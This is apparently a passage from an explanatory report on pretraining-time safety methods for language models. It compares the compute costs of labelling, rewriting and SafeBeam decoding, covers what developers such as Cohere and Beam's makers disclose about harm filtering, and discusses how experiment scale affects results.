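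Castillo and colleagues report that labelling took 5% to 10% of their computing budget. The share was this low only because Mancelle-3B trained on the same text nearly ten times. For an equivalent corpus used once, they estimate that labelling would take about 50% as much compute as pretraining, close to the 44% in the table. A developer who only wants to separate harmful from harmless text, rather than label hundreds of concepts, can use a much smaller labeller.

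Rewriting takes more computation per token because a model has to generate the new text. By the same calculation, producing SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining SafeLM. The true figure was probably higher, since generating text uses processors less efficiently than reading it.

SafeBeam needs extra computation every time someone uses the model. Sam and colleagues kept 10 candidate texts and considered four possible next tokens for each, so SafeBeam has to run the model 40 times to extend the response by one token, compared with once for ordinary decoding. Processors can do much of this in parallel, so responses would not take 40 times as long, but a company with many users would still need far more computing power.

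### What developers disclose

Like OpenAI and Reflection, Cohere has filtered harmful text out of pretraining data. It did so for its model Command A in 2025. No major developer appears to have disclosed using harmfulness labels in pretraining since Google did for PaLM 2 in 2023. Developers publish too little about their data to rule out undisclosed use.

Beam's developers already had much of what they needed to label documents. They computed quality signals and classifier scores for 97 billion web documents, but used these to decide which documents to keep and how often to repeat them. For safety, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they relied on both filtering and post-training. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model for safety and alignment, with safety examples making up 1.6% of the data, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They then trained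 Beam to imitate both this copy and another that specialised in tasks such as programming.

The published experiments with labels used far less computation than Beam. SafeLM was trained on 600 billion tokens and Beam on 23.8 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so Beam took about 550 times as much as SafeLM and more than a million times as much as Korbak and colleagues' models.

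Reflection tested pretraining changes on a series of models with about 0.3 billion to 6 billion active parameters and found little useful signal below 0.5 billion, which suggests caution about the smallest experiments. Mancelle-400M, Korbak and colleagues' models, and the models that Li and colleagues used to study drug facts and the spacing of verdicts are all below that size. But Reflection was measuring how efficiently models learned to predict text, and the minimum size for a useful safety experiment may be different.

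The best amount of filtering can also change with scale. Reflection divided its English web text into 20 quality levels and tested how many to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three levels and the largest with the top six. Because Beam's training run would be much longer than these tests, Reflection kept the top nine. A long run on a small selection repeats the same documents many times. Similarly, a strict harm filter might barely reduce performance in a small experiment but remove text needed for a full-sized run.
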